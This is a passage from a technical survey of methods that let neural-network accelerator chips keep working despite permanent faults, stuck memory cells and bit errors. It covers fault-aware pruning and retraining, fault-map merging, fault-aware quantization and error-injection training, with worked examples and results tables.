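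This is much faster than retraining. According to Hanif, SalvageDNN takes about 2 minutes on an ordinary processor for VGG11, an 11-layer image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, whereas one pass of retraining through the data takes about 100 minutes on a graphics processor. *Towards Energy-Efficient and Secure Edge AI*, a later overview by the developers of SalvageDNN, also mentions the problem of missing training data. Rearranging by the size of the weights requires no data.

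Rearranging the weights cannot reduce the number lost. With 1% of units faulty, there are usually enough unimportant weights to assign to them, but with 50% faulty, the network loses half its weights however they are arranged. *Reduce* (2023), a paper on reducing the overhead of retraining, describes rearrangement as an improvement on plain pruning and presents retraining as the way to avoid a significant loss of accuracy. A program can also combine the two methods by rearranging the weights first and then retraining the network.

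Designers of other kinds of hardware also map networks around defects. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) describes a cluster of 16 prototype chips that multiply inside flash memory. A remapping step moves weights from defective columns to spare ones, and the network loses nothing if there are enough spares. *RescueSNN* shuffles the bits within a weight so that the important ones avoid faulty cells. If the top cell of an 8-bit register is stuck, for example, storing the lowest bit there reduces the largest possible error from 128 to 1. The chip needs extra switches to put the bits back in order before using the weight.

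### Retraining the remaining weights

Fault-aware retraining begins with the finished network and the fault map of one chip. The program sets every weight on a faulty unit to zero and then repeats two steps. It updates all the weights by gradient descent, as in ordinary training, and it sets the pruned weights back to zero. In one formula:

W ← M ⊙ (W − η ∂L/∂W)

L is the loss, η is the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices element by element. The mask M is 0 for every weight on a faulty unit and 1 for every other weight. Without the mask, training would give the pruned weights new values that the chip cannot use.

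An example with one output shows how the remaining weights compensate. With inputs of 4 and 5 and weights of 2 and 1, the correct output is 13. Bypassing the second weight sets it to zero and reduces the output to 8. If the loss is ½(y − 13)², where y is the output, the gradient is −20 for the first weight and −25 for the second. With a learning rate of 0.01, the update changes the weights to 2.2 and 0.25, and the mask returns the second one to zero. The output is now 8.8. After 20 such steps, it is about 12.85, and the first weight is approaching 3.25, the value at which it produces 13 on its own.

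That new weight is correct only when the second input is 1.25 times the first. For inputs of 4 and 0, the original network gives 8 and the retrained one gives about 13. So retraining works to the extent that a layer's inputs carry overlapping information, because one input can then replace another. In a real network, the later layers also adapt, and the loss depends only on the final output, so the individual sums do not have to return to their old values.

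Zhang and colleagues' published algorithm lists one weight update and one reset of the pruned weights per epoch (a complete pass through the training data), but an epoch usually contains many gradient steps. If a program resets the pruned weights only at the end of an epoch, they become nonzero in the meantime and the other weights adapt to them, so the reset undoes part of the training. Resetting after every step avoids this problem.

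Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three networks they had trained from scratch: one for handwritten digits (MNIST), one for recorded speech (TIMIT), and AlexNet for photographs (PASCAL VOC2007). They simulated a 256 × 256 array, placed the faulty units uniformly at random and repeated each experiment with ten different placements.

| Network | Pruning alone | Pruning and retraining, 50% of units faulty |
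|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | negligible loss up to 25% faulty | close to fault-free accuracy |
| Speech (TIMIT) | negligible loss up to 25% faulty | 0.1% loss |
| Photographs (AlexNet) | marked loss as faults increase | 8% loss |

An array with 32,768 broken units can thus recognise speech almost as well as a perfect one, and just as fast. These results show that the networks contained many more weights than they needed, but not that manufacturers should expect to sell chips with that many faults. At lower fault rates, the bypass circuit recovers most of the lost accuracy. A chip with four faulty units is useless for speech recognition if those units stay active, but if the chip bypasses them, the loss of accuracy is negligible even without retraining. Retraining becomes important when a large share of the units is faulty or when the network has little spare capacity.

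Retraining can also be short. With 25% of units faulty, AlexNet was only slightly less accurate after 5 epochs, which took 12 minutes, than after 25, which took an hour.

Retraining took only 12 minutes largely because the dataset is small. An hour for 25 epochs is 2.4 minutes per epoch on VOC2007, which contains about 10,000 photographs. ImageNet has more than a million, and at Hanif's rate of 100 minutes per epoch, five epochs of VGG11 would take over eight hours. The networks and probably the graphics processors also differ, so the comparison is rough, but the 12-minute figure is little help in estimating how long a larger model would take to retrain.

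### Training with the faulty unit still active

Bypassing discards everything a faulty unit could contribute, even if its defect is minor. If the lowest bit of a weight register is stuck at 1, a weight of 100 becomes 101, but bypassing the unit makes the weight 0. Ait Alama, Sakpal and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults*, object that pruning wastes capacity in this way, and that small networks have little to spare. Their alternative, presented at an IEEE symposium on defects and fault tolerance in October 2025, keeps the faulty unit in use and makes its behaviour part of the network.

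Their simulator reproduces a systolic array with one bit stuck at 0 or 1, either in a weight register or on a link between two units. During retraining, the network computes its output with the fault in place, and the gradient includes the effect of the fault. If F is the function that turns an intended weight w into the weight the unit really uses, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂F(w) × F′(w)

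For a stuck bit in an integer or in the fraction of a floating-point number, the faulty weight differs from the intended one by a fixed amount within each range of values, so the derivative F′ is 1 almost everywhere and the gradient has its usual form. A stuck exponent bit multiplies the affected values by a power of two, and F′ equals that factor. In both cases, training computes the loss the faulty chip would produce and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Researchers have trained networks in a similar way for memories with known errors at low voltage.

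Fine-tuning helps little when the error is enormous, as it can be with exponent bits, but scaling the weights can avoid some of these errors. In the 16-bit format of Google's TPUs, the top exponent bit is 1 only for numbers with a magnitude of 2 or more. If this bit is stuck at 0 in a weight register, a weight of 0.75 is unaffected, while a weight of 3 becomes almost zero. A program can divide the weights by 4 before loading them, so that 3 becomes 0.75, and multiply the result by 4 afterwards. Because 4 is a power of two, the division changes only the exponent and causes no rounding error.

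Ait Alama and colleagues tested their methods on fully connected and convolutional networks with MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For the faults the methods cover, accuracy matched or nearly matched that of fault-free hardware. However, the methods cover only some of the possible stuck-at faults, and the fault model is limited to a single stuck bit, whereas Zhang and colleagues pruned networks to work around tens of thousands of broken units. It is an open question whether training can cope with many active faults whose errors add up in the same column.

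The objection about wasted capacity is weakest for this kind of fault. Bypassing one faulty unit in a 256 × 256 array removes about 0.0015% of a large layer's weights, which even a small network can tolerate losing. On a 4 × 4 array, it would remove 6%. The digit network of Zhang and colleagues had only three hidden layers of 256 neurons, yet it tolerated the loss of a quarter of the array. Capacity is a more serious concern for small arrays, high fault rates and demanding tasks.

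A stronger argument for the approach is that it requires no change to the hardware. Fault-aware pruning cannot be used on a chip without bypass paths, because setting a weight to zero does not stop a faulty adder from producing errors. The methods of Ait Alama and colleagues need only the storage, normalisation and activation units that accelerators already contain, so they could extend the life of chips already in service. However, a bypass requires only the position of the faulty unit, while fine-tuning with the fault in place also requires knowing which bit is stuck and at what value. The test by Venkatasubramanian and colleagues provides some of this information by estimating the location and size of the error in a weight register.

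### Retraining spiking networks

Neurons in a spiking neural network exchange pulses instead of graded activations. Each neuron adds the weights of the inputs that have just fired to a running total, called the membrane potential, and fires when this total exceeds a threshold. The inputs are 0 or 1, so the array needs adders but no multipliers. Pruning changes the totals, so a threshold that suited the original network may then be too high or too low.

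Siddique and Hoque, in *Improving Reliability of Spiking Neural Networks through Fault Aware Threshold Voltage Optimization*, found that this choice can decide whether retraining succeeds. With 30% of units faulty, a digit classifier recovered to 99% accuracy when they retrained it with a threshold of 0.55, but a threshold of 0.45 left it almost 73% below its original accuracy. With 60% faulty, 0.7 worked and 0.5 did not. Their method, FalVolt, avoids a search for the right value by learning one threshold per layer during retraining, together with the weights. Firing is all-or-nothing and so has no useful gradient, so FalVolt replaces it in the gradient calculation with

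γ max(0, 1 − |z|), where z = v/V − 1

Here v is the membrane potential, V is the threshold, and γ is a constant. The gradient is largest when the neuron is about to fire, where a small change in the threshold can determine whether it fires.

On a simulated 256 × 256 array, eight faulty units reduced accuracy on MNIST from 99% to 50%. FalVolt restored the original accuracy on MNIST and two event-camera datasets, even with 60% of units faulty. It also needed about half as many epochs as pruning and retraining without threshold adjustment. On MNIST with 30% of units faulty, for example, it needed 10 epochs instead of about 25. The comparison somewhat favors FalVolt, because Siddique and Hoque fixed the competing method's threshold at 1.0 instead of tuning it. The bypass circuitry increased area by 8%, close to the figure for conventional arrays.

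### Errors in the fault map

All the methods that bypass faulty units depend on finding them. Wrongly flagging a sound unit removes a few weights from the network, but missing a faulty one leaves it active, and a few active faults are enough to ruin the results. Bypassing a unit is therefore safer when its test result is doubtful. On a chip with half its units faulty, a map that omitted just four of the faulty units would still be 99.99% complete. Zhang and colleagues did not test incomplete maps, but their retraining does not prepare a network for large errors that it has never encountered.

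The map must also identify the row of each faulty unit. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues point out that earlier software-based tests identified only the column. An engineer with such a map would have to bypass the whole column. In the 8 × 8 example, the network would then lose 16 weights instead of 4. Outputs y₂ and y₆ would disappear because they would have no working units, and retraining the same layer could not restore them.

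Even a perfect fault map goes out of date as the chip ages, and *LLM-PRISM* notes that latent defects can also become active early in a chip's working life. Regular testing can find some of these new faults with little delay. Each round of Venkatasubramanian and colleagues' test adds at most two clock cycles, less than 0.1% of the time the array needs for one block of a matrix product, although it covers only weight registers. After a new fault appears, the chip can bypass the faulty unit immediately, which may be enough at low fault rates. Retraining is seldom possible inside a deployed device such as a car or a camera.

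### A separate model for every chip

A retrained network fits one chip's pattern of faults. It works just as well on a fault-free chip, but on another faulty chip it loses a second set of weights. If both chips have 25% of their units faulty in unrelated places, the network keeps only about 56% of its weights and has not been retrained for that combination. An operator with many such chips must therefore track which version belongs to which chip, and cannot move work freely between them.

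Every improvement to the original network also means retraining the version for each faulty chip, so the total amount of retraining grows with the number of faulty chips. In safety-critical products, someone also has to test each version, because two networks with the same average accuracy can make different mistakes. SalvageDNN avoids the retraining, but each version still needs testing because each chip loses its own set of weights.

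The results at high fault rates come from small networks, and many are old. AlexNet was six years old when Zhang and colleagues used it, and their other two networks had only fully connected layers. *Optimized fault-tolerant data processing module for high-reliability CNN accelerator* (2026) still cites their 8% loss at a 50% fault rate as evidence that bypassing works, but it wrongly describes the method as a way to manage timing errors. Timing errors come and go, so they do not fit a fixed list of faulty units.

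## The cost of retraining for many different chips

Fault-aware retraining may take only minutes for one chip, but a manufacturer with a thousand faulty chips has to repeat it a thousand times. The total is easy to write down:

total training time = number of chips × epochs per chip × time per epoch

*eFAT* (Hanif and Shafique, 2023) measured the last factor on a computer with one RTX 3080 graphics card. An epoch took 13.9 seconds for VGG11 on the small CIFAR-10 photographs and 150 minutes for VGG16, a 16-layer classifier, on ImageNet. The table applies these times to 1,000 chips.

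| Network and images | One epoch | 0.1 epochs per chip | 1 epoch per chip | 5 epochs per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 13.9 seconds | 23 minutes | 3.9 hours | 19 hours |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 150 minutes | 250 hours | 2,500 hours | 12,500 hours |

The card dates from 2020, so these are historical figures, and current hardware is faster.

Whether 2,500 hours of retraining is too much depends on the price of the chips. If a graphics card costs $0.50 per hour, one epoch on ImageNet adds $1.25 to the cost of each chip. That is negligible for a data-centre accelerator but not for a cheap chip in a doorbell camera. Each chip can be retrained independently, so a hundred cards working in parallel would finish in 25 hours.

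Some hardware needs separate training for every chip, not just the defective ones. *Hardware-conscious Software Training for Deep Neural Network Inference Accelerator Chips* (2026) proposes individual training for analogue chips, whose amplifiers all have slightly different voltage offsets. By contrast, a network trained to tolerate random errors needs to be trained only once for all chips. Most work on making retraining faster still retrains separately for each faulty chip, but tries to use fewer epochs.

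### How much retraining each chip needs

Giving every chip the same number of retraining epochs wastes time on chips with few faults and may leave others below the required accuracy. *Reduce*, also by Hanif and Shafique, uses three steps to adjust the number of epochs to each chip's fault rate.

The first step measures how the network responds to faults. A program generates random fault maps at a series of fault rates, retrains the network on each map and records how many epochs the network needs to reach a target accuracy. The eFAT version starts from the lowest fault rate among the real chips and spaces the rates more closely at the low end. Each increase is a fixed fraction of the current rate, up to a maximum. With a fraction of one half and a maximum of five percentage points, a series that starts at 4% continues with 6%, 9%, 13.5% and 18.5%.

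In the second step, the program looks up each chip's fault rate in this table and interpolates between the two nearest entries. If networks needed 0.1 epochs at a fault rate of 10% and 0.2 epochs at 15%, a chip with 12% of its units faulty would get 0.14 epochs. In the third step, the network goes through ordinary fault-aware retraining for that long, using the chip's own fault map.

The first step repeats each measurement five times because two chips with the same fault rate can lose weights of very different importance. Suppose the five trials at one fault rate needed 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.14 and 0.22 epochs. The mean is 0.12, but two of the five networks would have missed the target with that much training. Hanif and Shafique therefore use the maximum, which in this example requires nearly twice as much training as the mean but leaves far fewer chips below the target.

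The selection does not guarantee the target accuracy, although they say it does. If a real chip resembles the five simulated ones, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the six in the training it needs, so it has a one-in-six chance of needing more than any of them. Reducing that chance to 1% would take 99 trials per fault rate. Testing each network after retraining and giving more training to those that fail would take less computation.

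The test of *Reduce* used VGG11 on CIFAR-10, a simulated 256 × 256 array with bypass paths, 100 faulty chips and a target accuracy of 91%. When every chip got the same amount of training, more chips reached the target as that amount rose. *Reduce* brought more chips to the target with less training than this uniform approach. Average training in the comparison ranged from about 0.05 to 0.2 epochs per chip, or 0.7 to 2.8 seconds on the RTX 3080. Even at the highest average, retraining all 100 chips would take under five minutes, so the method saved very little time on this task. The savings would matter for a network like VGG16 on ImageNet, which the test did not include.

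Producing the table of epochs also requires training. For illustration, running five trials at each of ten fault rates, with 0.2 epochs per trial, would take 10 epochs, the same as retraining 100 chips for 0.1 epochs each. An operator with a few dozen faulty chips would do better to retrain each one until it passes.

Fractions of an epoch are also hard to compare between datasets, because an epoch of ImageNet contains about 25 times as many images as one of CIFAR-10. When Ait Alama and colleagues fine-tuned VGG16 around a single stuck bit, they used 5,000 ImageNet images for at most five epochs. Processing those 25,000 images at most, about 2% of a full pass through ImageNet, would take about three minutes at the speed measured for eFAT. For 1,000 chips, this would reduce the total from 2,500 hours to about 50. The comparison favors the shorter retraining, since the stuck bit had lowered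 accuracy by only about half a percentage point in the 16-bit format of Google's TPUs, and simulating the fault slows training. A network that has lost a tenth of its weights may need more examples.

### When two chips can share one retraining

The eFAT method also reduces retraining by retraining one network for two chips. It merges their fault maps, so that a unit counts as faulty if it is faulty in either chip. Every weight on those units is set to zero, so the network gives identical answers on both chips and needs only one accuracy test.

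The disadvantage is a higher fault rate. If the faults in chips A and B are independent, the merged map has a fault rate of

p = p_A + p_B − p_A × p_B

Two maps at 10% combine to 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19, or 19%. Merging therefore saves work only if one retraining at 19% costs less than two at 10%. In symbols, with C(p) for the cost of retraining at fault rate p, the condition is

C(0.19) < 2 × C(0.10)

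Merging these two maps, each with a 10% fault rate, gives one with a 19% fault rate. If the amount of retraining needed were proportional to the fault rate, the merged map would need 1.9 times as much as one of the original maps, which is 5% less than retraining for the two separately. If it grew with the square of the fault rate, the merged map would need 3.61 times as much, compared with 2 for separate retraining. Hanif and Shafique found that it usually grows exponentially, in which case merging saves retraining only if the fault rate must rise by more than nine percentage points to double the amount needed. Merging never saves retraining if the chips already meet the target without it.

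Merging two fault maps is more likely to save retraining when the faults overlap. If half of each chip's faulty units are in the same positions, the merged rate is 15% instead of 19%, and if the maps are identical, it stays at 10%. The eFAT program therefore searches for maps that are worth merging. It sorts the maps by fault rate and starts with the lowest, where the amount of retraining needed rises most slowly with the fault rate. For each map, it picks a limited number of others at random and uses the table to estimate how much retraining each merger would save. If the best merger saves any, the merged map replaces the two originals in the list and can be merged again in a later round.

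*TRe-Map* (Hoang, Hanif and Shafique, 2021) had earlier proposed merging fault maps, but without a systematic way to choose which ones to merge. Hanif and Shafique simulated 100 faulty chips with fault rates averaging 10% and a standard deviation of two percentage points. They tested a version of TRe-Map by dividing the chips into random pairs and retraining one network per pair. This did worse than retraining for each chip separately. eFAT brought more networks to the target than either method, with less training.

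The condition above explains why random pairing failed. With 0.1 epochs allowed per chip, a pair gets one run of 0.2 epochs, which is too little if a network with 19% of its units faulty needs more than twice as much retraining as one with 10%. The merged network also has less capacity, because it can use only the 81% of units that work on both chips, although each chip has 90% of its units working.

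The experiment is weaker evidence for choosing partners by overlap. Two random fault maps with 10% of units faulty on a 256 × 256 array share about 655 faulty units, and chance changes that number by only about 23, or 0.04% of the array, so searching among partners with the same fault rate gains almost nothing. eFAT's advantage in this test probably came from adjusting the amount of training to the fault rate. *Reduce* already did this, but the comparison did not include it. Real chips might overlap more, for example if a weak spot in the design made the same units fail on many chips. Measured fault maps from a production line would show whether they do.

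*LCAP* (2026), a paper on optical accelerators, describes calibrating each chip separately as a recurring cost. Its method first learns a correction common to all chips, then estimates a small individual correction from a few measurements of each new chip's outputs. This works when chips deviate from the design in similar ways, but randomly placed defects in a digital array have no common part to learn.

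### Costs outside the training run

Someone has to find a chip's faults before a network is retrained for it. The test by Venkatasubramanian and colleagues allows for only one fault per column, so it suits a chip in service that develops a single new fault. A manufacturer would need another method to make the first map of a chip's faults.

The test also takes two rounds on a large 8-bit array, because only 31 inputs below 128 can be used without any two sharing a factor. Each row gets a different pair of inputs. If a row receives 3 in the first round and 2 in the second, and its weight is too low by 2, the column's output is off by −6 and then by −4. The ratio of the second error to the first, 2/3, identifies the row, and dividing −6 by 3 gives the weight's error of −2. An earlier hardware method also locates individual faulty units and covers more kinds of faults, but it takes 1,024 cycles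 on a 256 × 256 array and adds about 1.74% to the array's area.

The chip's owner may also lack the training data, such as the patient scans used to train a medical network. This is less of a problem for mild faults, because Ait Alama and colleagues found that 1,000 examples were enough to retrain their two smallest networks and 20,000 were enough for AlexNet. The network's supplier could retrain it instead, but would need the fault map of every customer's chip.

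VGG16 has about 138 million weights, so storing 1,000 retrained versions with 8-bit weights takes only 138 gigabytes. Testing them is a greater burden. Running ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs through VGG16 would take two to three minutes on the RTX 3080, assuming that a pass without gradient calculations is about 2.5 times as fast as a training step. That is nearly as long as the three-minute fine-tuning above, and adds about 40 hours for 1,000 chips. *ESupNNet* (2026), a proposal for detecting soft errors, objects that fault-aware training cannot directly reuse a network that has already passed validation. The training it discusses uses random errors, so one new validation would cover every chip, whereas retraining for each chip would require one per version.

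Because chips age, the formula must also include the number of times each chip needs a new network. Sarmadi and colleagues simulated a small four-layer digit classifier, built entirely in hardware, at different levels of ageing, measured as the percentage of time a transistor spends under stress rather than in years. At 0.8 volts, accuracy dropped substantially only at a level of about 30%, where it was 30% lower than in a new chip. At 35%, it was up to 70% lower. At 0.6 volts, accuracy had already fallen by more than half at 20%. An operator who waited for accuracy to decline before retraining would have little warning of a large loss.

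A fresh fault map would not help much either, because timing errors do not stay in fixed units. Sarmadi and colleagues instead added random noise to the outputs of the network's layers during training, basing the noise on the errors in their simulations. This raised accuracy by around 52% at 0.8 volts and an ageing level of 45%. Adding noise to the gradients also improved accuracy on aged chips but reduced it on new ones.

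Slowing the clock worked better than either. Lengthening the clock period by 2.7%, from 0.185 to 0.190 nanoseconds, kept accuracy stable almost to the end of the chip's life at 0.8 volts. Most owners would surely prefer this slowdown to retraining every few years. Training with noise can reduce the slowdown further, since a period of 0.187 nanoseconds was then enough up to an ageing level of almost 50%. These results come from one tiny network and 500 test images, so the exact thresholds will differ on other chips.

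### Substitutes that skip retraining

Some methods adapt a network to a faulty chip in seconds, without computing any gradients. *FAQ* (Hanif and Shafique, 2023) proposes fault-aware quantization for accelerators with stuck cells in their weight memory. Quantization rounds weights to values that a number format can store. A memory location with a stuck cell can store only some of these values, so the method rounds each weight to the nearest value that its location can store.

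Suppose the cell that stores the 64 bit of an 8-bit signed weight is stuck at 1. A weight of 23 then becomes 87, an error of 64. This location can store only the values from −64 to −1 and from 64 to 127. Storing −1, the closest of these to 23, reduces the error to 24.

A lookup table makes the conversion fast. Each of the eight cells is sound, stuck at 0 or stuck at 1, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 fault patterns. For each pattern, the table lists the best substitute for each of the 256 possible weights. Building the table took 1.3 seconds on an ordinary processor, and converting a network took another 2.3 to 2.6 seconds, less than 5% of the time for one epoch of retraining ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10.

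Hanif and Shafique tested the method on several image classifiers. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy in percentage points was:

| Share of memory cells stuck | Without fault-aware quantization | With fault-aware quantization |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8 | 0.65 |
| 4% | 79.5 | 3.15 |

These rates refer to single memory cells, so if 4% of cells are stuck, about 28% of the 8-bit weights have at least one stuck cell. At this moderate fault rate, fault-aware quantization alone gave 90.23% accuracy after a few seconds of rounding, about the same as the 90.13% from five epochs of ordinary fault-aware retraining.

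At higher fault rates, rounding alone is not enough, but it makes retraining far more effective. With 20% of cells stuck, five epochs of retraining restored ResNet-18 to only 42%, compared with 90.4% when the program also rounded the weights to values the memory could store. The example suggests why. As ordinary training lowers the intended weight from 23 towards 0, the stored weight falls only from 87 to 64. It reaches −1 only once the intended weight drops below zero. Small gradient steps may never lower the intended weight that far, whereas rounding changes the stored weight to −1 immediately.

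Later work combines the same rounding with training. *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training* (2025) reports that a 4-bit ResNet-18 tolerated up to 20% faulty bits on ImageNet. A 4-bit weight has fewer bits that can fail than an 8-bit weight, so this percentage is not directly comparable with 8-bit results.

Fault-aware quantization needs a complete map of the stuck cells and their values. It also handles faults only in the weight memory, so a chip with a faulty adder still needs a bypass. The scaling methods of Ait Alama and colleagues handle some faults in the array's links and registers without retraining, but their techniques add 17.8% to the running time on average. Unlike retraining, which is done only once, this delay recurs every time the network runs.

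A method for resistive memory needs no fault map at all. Quan, Fouda and colleagues (2022), in *Training-Free Stuck-At Fault Mitigation for ReRAM-Based Deep Learning Accelerators*, call it forward-parameter tuning. It relies on batch normalisation, a step in many image classifiers that rescales the output x of a layer:

y = γ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of x recorded during training, γ and β are learned constants, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Stuck cells change the distribution of x, but the network keeps using the old μ and σ. For example, if faults change the mean of x from 1 to 3 and its standard deviation from 1 to 2, the normalised values have a mean of 2 instead of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. Forward-parameter tuning runs some images through the faulty chip, measures the new mean and standard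 deviation, and replaces the old ones without changing the weights.

The images need no labels, and 1,024 of them gave an accuracy within 0.5% of the best result. Quan and colleagues report that the method was 152 times faster than ten epochs of retraining on CIFAR-10. Most of the speedup comes from using 32 batches of images instead of nearly 2,000, and the rest from skipping the gradient calculations.

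On handwritten digits, forward-parameter tuning matched retraining up to a fault rate of about 20%, but on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet it recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Correcting the mean and spread of an output cannot restore information that the faults destroyed. For example, if a stuck weight makes a neuron respond to the wrong images, the neuron will still do so after rescaling.

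Most of these tests used networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. Such networks suit the method because a stuck cell is more likely to hold the right value by chance when there are only two values. In one example with two cells per weight and 10% of cells stuck, a weight of +1 had a 9.75% chance of being wrong, and a weight of 0.5 on hardware with more levels had a 14.5% chance. Networks with several bits per weight also need a separate normalisation circuit, which the designers estimate uses about 2.6% of the chip's power. The same correction might help a digital array with bypassed units, since missing products also shift a layer's outputs, but Quan and colleagues tested only resistive memory.

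Rearranging weights around stuck cells is another option for such memories. In Quan and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, two older rearrangement methods worked well with 10% of cells stuck but failed badly at 20% unless followed by forward-parameter tuning. More recent work focuses on reducing the extra hardware that rearrangement needs. *Data Flow-Aware Weight Remapping for Efficient Fault Tolerance in ReRAM-Based Accelerators* reports accuracy within 0.7% of a conventional method's at a 20% fault rate, with 86.5% less added area. *Dataflow-Preserving, Overhead-Free Weight Remapping for Fault-Tolerant ReRAM-Based In-Memory Computing* reorders whole filters before the network runs, much as SalvageDNN does. Both of these newer methods still need a fault map for each chip.

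## Training against errors whose location is unknown

Error-injection training corrupts the network at random, with a new pattern of errors at every training step, so the network learns to give good answers whichever values are wrong. The finished network can run on any chip with similar errors, which avoids the need for a fault map and a separate network for every chip. The method also suits soft errors and timing errors, which no map can capture. In their survey, Liu and colleagues count it among the most common defences.

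### The training objective

For each batch of examples, the program computes one loss without errors and one with them, and minimises a weighted average:

L = (1 − a) L_clean + a L_faulty

The constant a lies between 0 and 1. At 0, this is ordinary training, and at 1, training uses only the loss with errors. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, set a to ½, which gives both losses equal weight. They study errors in the memory that holds the weights, where cells start to fail at low supply voltage. In their fault model, each stored bit flips with probability p. Their main network has 5.5 million weights, so with 8-bit weights and a p of 1%, each training step flips about 440,000 bits and changes 7.7% of the weights.

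For example, a weight of 0.30 in an 8-bit format that covers −1 to 1 in steps of 1/127 rounds to 38 steps (00100110 in binary), or 0.299. If an injected error flips the bit worth 64, the stored number becomes 102 and the weight becomes 0.803. The program computes one gradient at 0.299 and another at 0.803. If these gradients are 0.1 and 0.5, their average with a = ½ is 0.3, and a learning rate of 0.01 gives an update of 0.003. The program subtracts this from the original 0.30 and discards the corrupted copy. The new weight of 0.297 still rounds to 38 steps, but a second update of the same size gives 0.294, which rounds to 37. If the program kept only the rounded weights, each update of this size would be lost to rounding and the weight would stay at 38 steps.

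A small change in a value usually leaves its rounded result the same, so the true derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, and training would stop. Programs therefore use the straight-through estimator, which gives rounding a derivative of 1, as if it left the value unchanged. A flipped bit adds or subtracts a fixed amount, so it doesn't alter the derivative and only changes the point at which the program measures the gradient.

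Suppose that an output should be 1, the network produces it with a single weight w, and a fault always adds 0.5. The weighted loss is lowest at w = 1 − 0.5a, where a is the share given to the loss with faults. With a = ½, w is 0.75 and the output is off by 0.25 with or without the fault. With a = 1, the output is correct on a faulty chip and off by 0.5 on a fault-free one. Random bit flips go in both directions, so a real network gains less from such offsets, but the conflict between the two losses remains. Stutz and colleagues keep the clean loss to protect clean accuracy and because training on corrupted weights alone is less stable. They also wait until the clean loss has fallen below 1.75 before injecting errors, since errors from the start can prevent the network from learning at all. This wait is short, because guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3.

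Computing two losses roughly doubles the training time. Stutz and colleagues train for 250 epochs, so injection adds the equivalent of about 250 more, enough to retrain 250 faulty chips individually for one epoch each. Error injection is therefore worth the extra computation for a hundred thousand chips, but not for a few dozen with good fault maps.

### Narrowing the range of the weights

The harm from a flipped bit depends on the range of values that the number format covers. Flipping the top bit of a weight changes it by about half the width of that range, which is about 1.0 for a range of −1 to 1 and 0.25 for a range of −0.25 to 0.25. Stutz and colleagues therefore clip the weights during training, setting any weight that passes a fixed limit back to that limit.

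Clipping the weights makes a network more tolerant of bit errors because the network has to use more weights to produce outputs of the same size. Suppose that four weights of 0.25, on inputs that carry the same signal, replace one weight of 1.0. A flipped top bit then changes the sum by 0.25 instead of 1.0. These errors are four times as frequent because there are four top bits, but the mean squared error still falls to 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 of its former value. Smaller weights alone do not help, because dividing a layer's weights by four and multiplying its output by four turns an error of 0.25 back into 1.0.

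*Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same work, compared several limits on CIFAR-10. The networks had 8-bit weights and were trained without bit errors. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Largest weight allowed | No errors | 1% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 95.7 | 68.0 |
| 0.15 | 95.6 | 86.9 |
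| 0.10 | 95.2 | 91.1 |
| 0.05 | 94.6 | 92.8 |
| 0.025 | 92.9 | 91.8 |

A limit of 0.15 barely lowers clean accuracy and prevents most of the damage from errors. At 0.025, the network can no longer produce confident answers, and accuracy falls whether or not there are errors.

To test whether spreading the computation across many weights explains the benefit, the researchers trained other networks to aim for 90% confidence in the right label instead of the usual 100%. The lower target requires smaller differences between output scores, so the network has less need to use many weights. With a weight limit of 0.15, accuracy at 1% flipped bits fell from 86.9% to 70.6%, as the explanation predicts. With a limit of 0.05, accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because even 90% confidence then requires many weights.

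A single weight limit for the whole network affects some layers much more than others, because the first and last layers usually have the largest weights. Stutz and colleagues later scaled the limit to each layer. One such network reached 95.3% accuracy without errors and 93.5% with 1% of bits flipped, both higher than with the best single limit in the table.

Two changes to the number format, neither of which requires injected errors, can matter just as much. The first is to give each layer its own range. If all layers share one range, the layer with the largest weights sets it, and flipping the top bit of a weight in another layer can change it by many times the largest weight there. With only 0.05% of bits flipped, a network was 14.0% accurate with a shared range and 94.5% accurate with a separate range for each layer. The second change is to round to the nearest value instead of always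 rounding down. For clipped 4-bit weights, this raised accuracy with bit errors from 9.6% to 94.3%, although clean accuracy differed by only half a percentage point.

### What injection adds to clipping

Injecting errors during training helps less once the number format and range are well chosen. The next table shows results for networks with 8-bit weights, again on CIFAR-10. Each figure for faulty weights is an average over 50 random error patterns.

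| Training | No errors | 0.5% of bits flipped | 1% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping or injection | 95.7 | 88.7 | 68.0 | 31.4 |
| Clipping per layer | 95.0 | 93.8 | 93.0 | 91.9 |
| Clipping per layer, injection at 1% | 95.4 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 93.0 |

At a bit error rate of 1%, clipping recovered 25 percentage points of accuracy, and injecting errors during training added another 0.7. Injection also regained some of the clean accuracy lost to clipping here. Injection alone preserved the network's confidence slightly less well than clipping alone. It produced some unusually large weights, which widen the weight range and increase the error from every flipped top bit.

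Injecting errors during training helps more when errors are very frequent. On handwritten digits, with 2-bit weights and 12.5% of bits flipped, a network trained with errors misclassified 0.9% of the images, while one trained with clipping alone did no better than chance. But the advantage of error training over clipping alone shrank on TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, and Stutz and colleagues conclude that training with bit errors becomes more difficult there. For a large network, clipping is therefore the better method to try first, since it adds almost nothing to the training time.

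Clipping and injection also made accuracy vary less between error patterns. At 1% flipped bits, the standard deviation was 6 points for the unprotected network and 0.2 points with clipping and injection. A manufacturer who ships one network on many chips needs that consistency, because each customer gets one particular pattern.

### One network on many chips

Low-voltage memory errors stay in the same cells, so an engineer could also map them and train a network for one particular chip. To test whether such a network tolerates other error patterns, Stutz and colleagues trained one with clipped weights on a fixed pattern of errors that flipped 2.5% of bits. It reached 92.6% accuracy with that pattern but only 38.4% with random patterns at the same rate.

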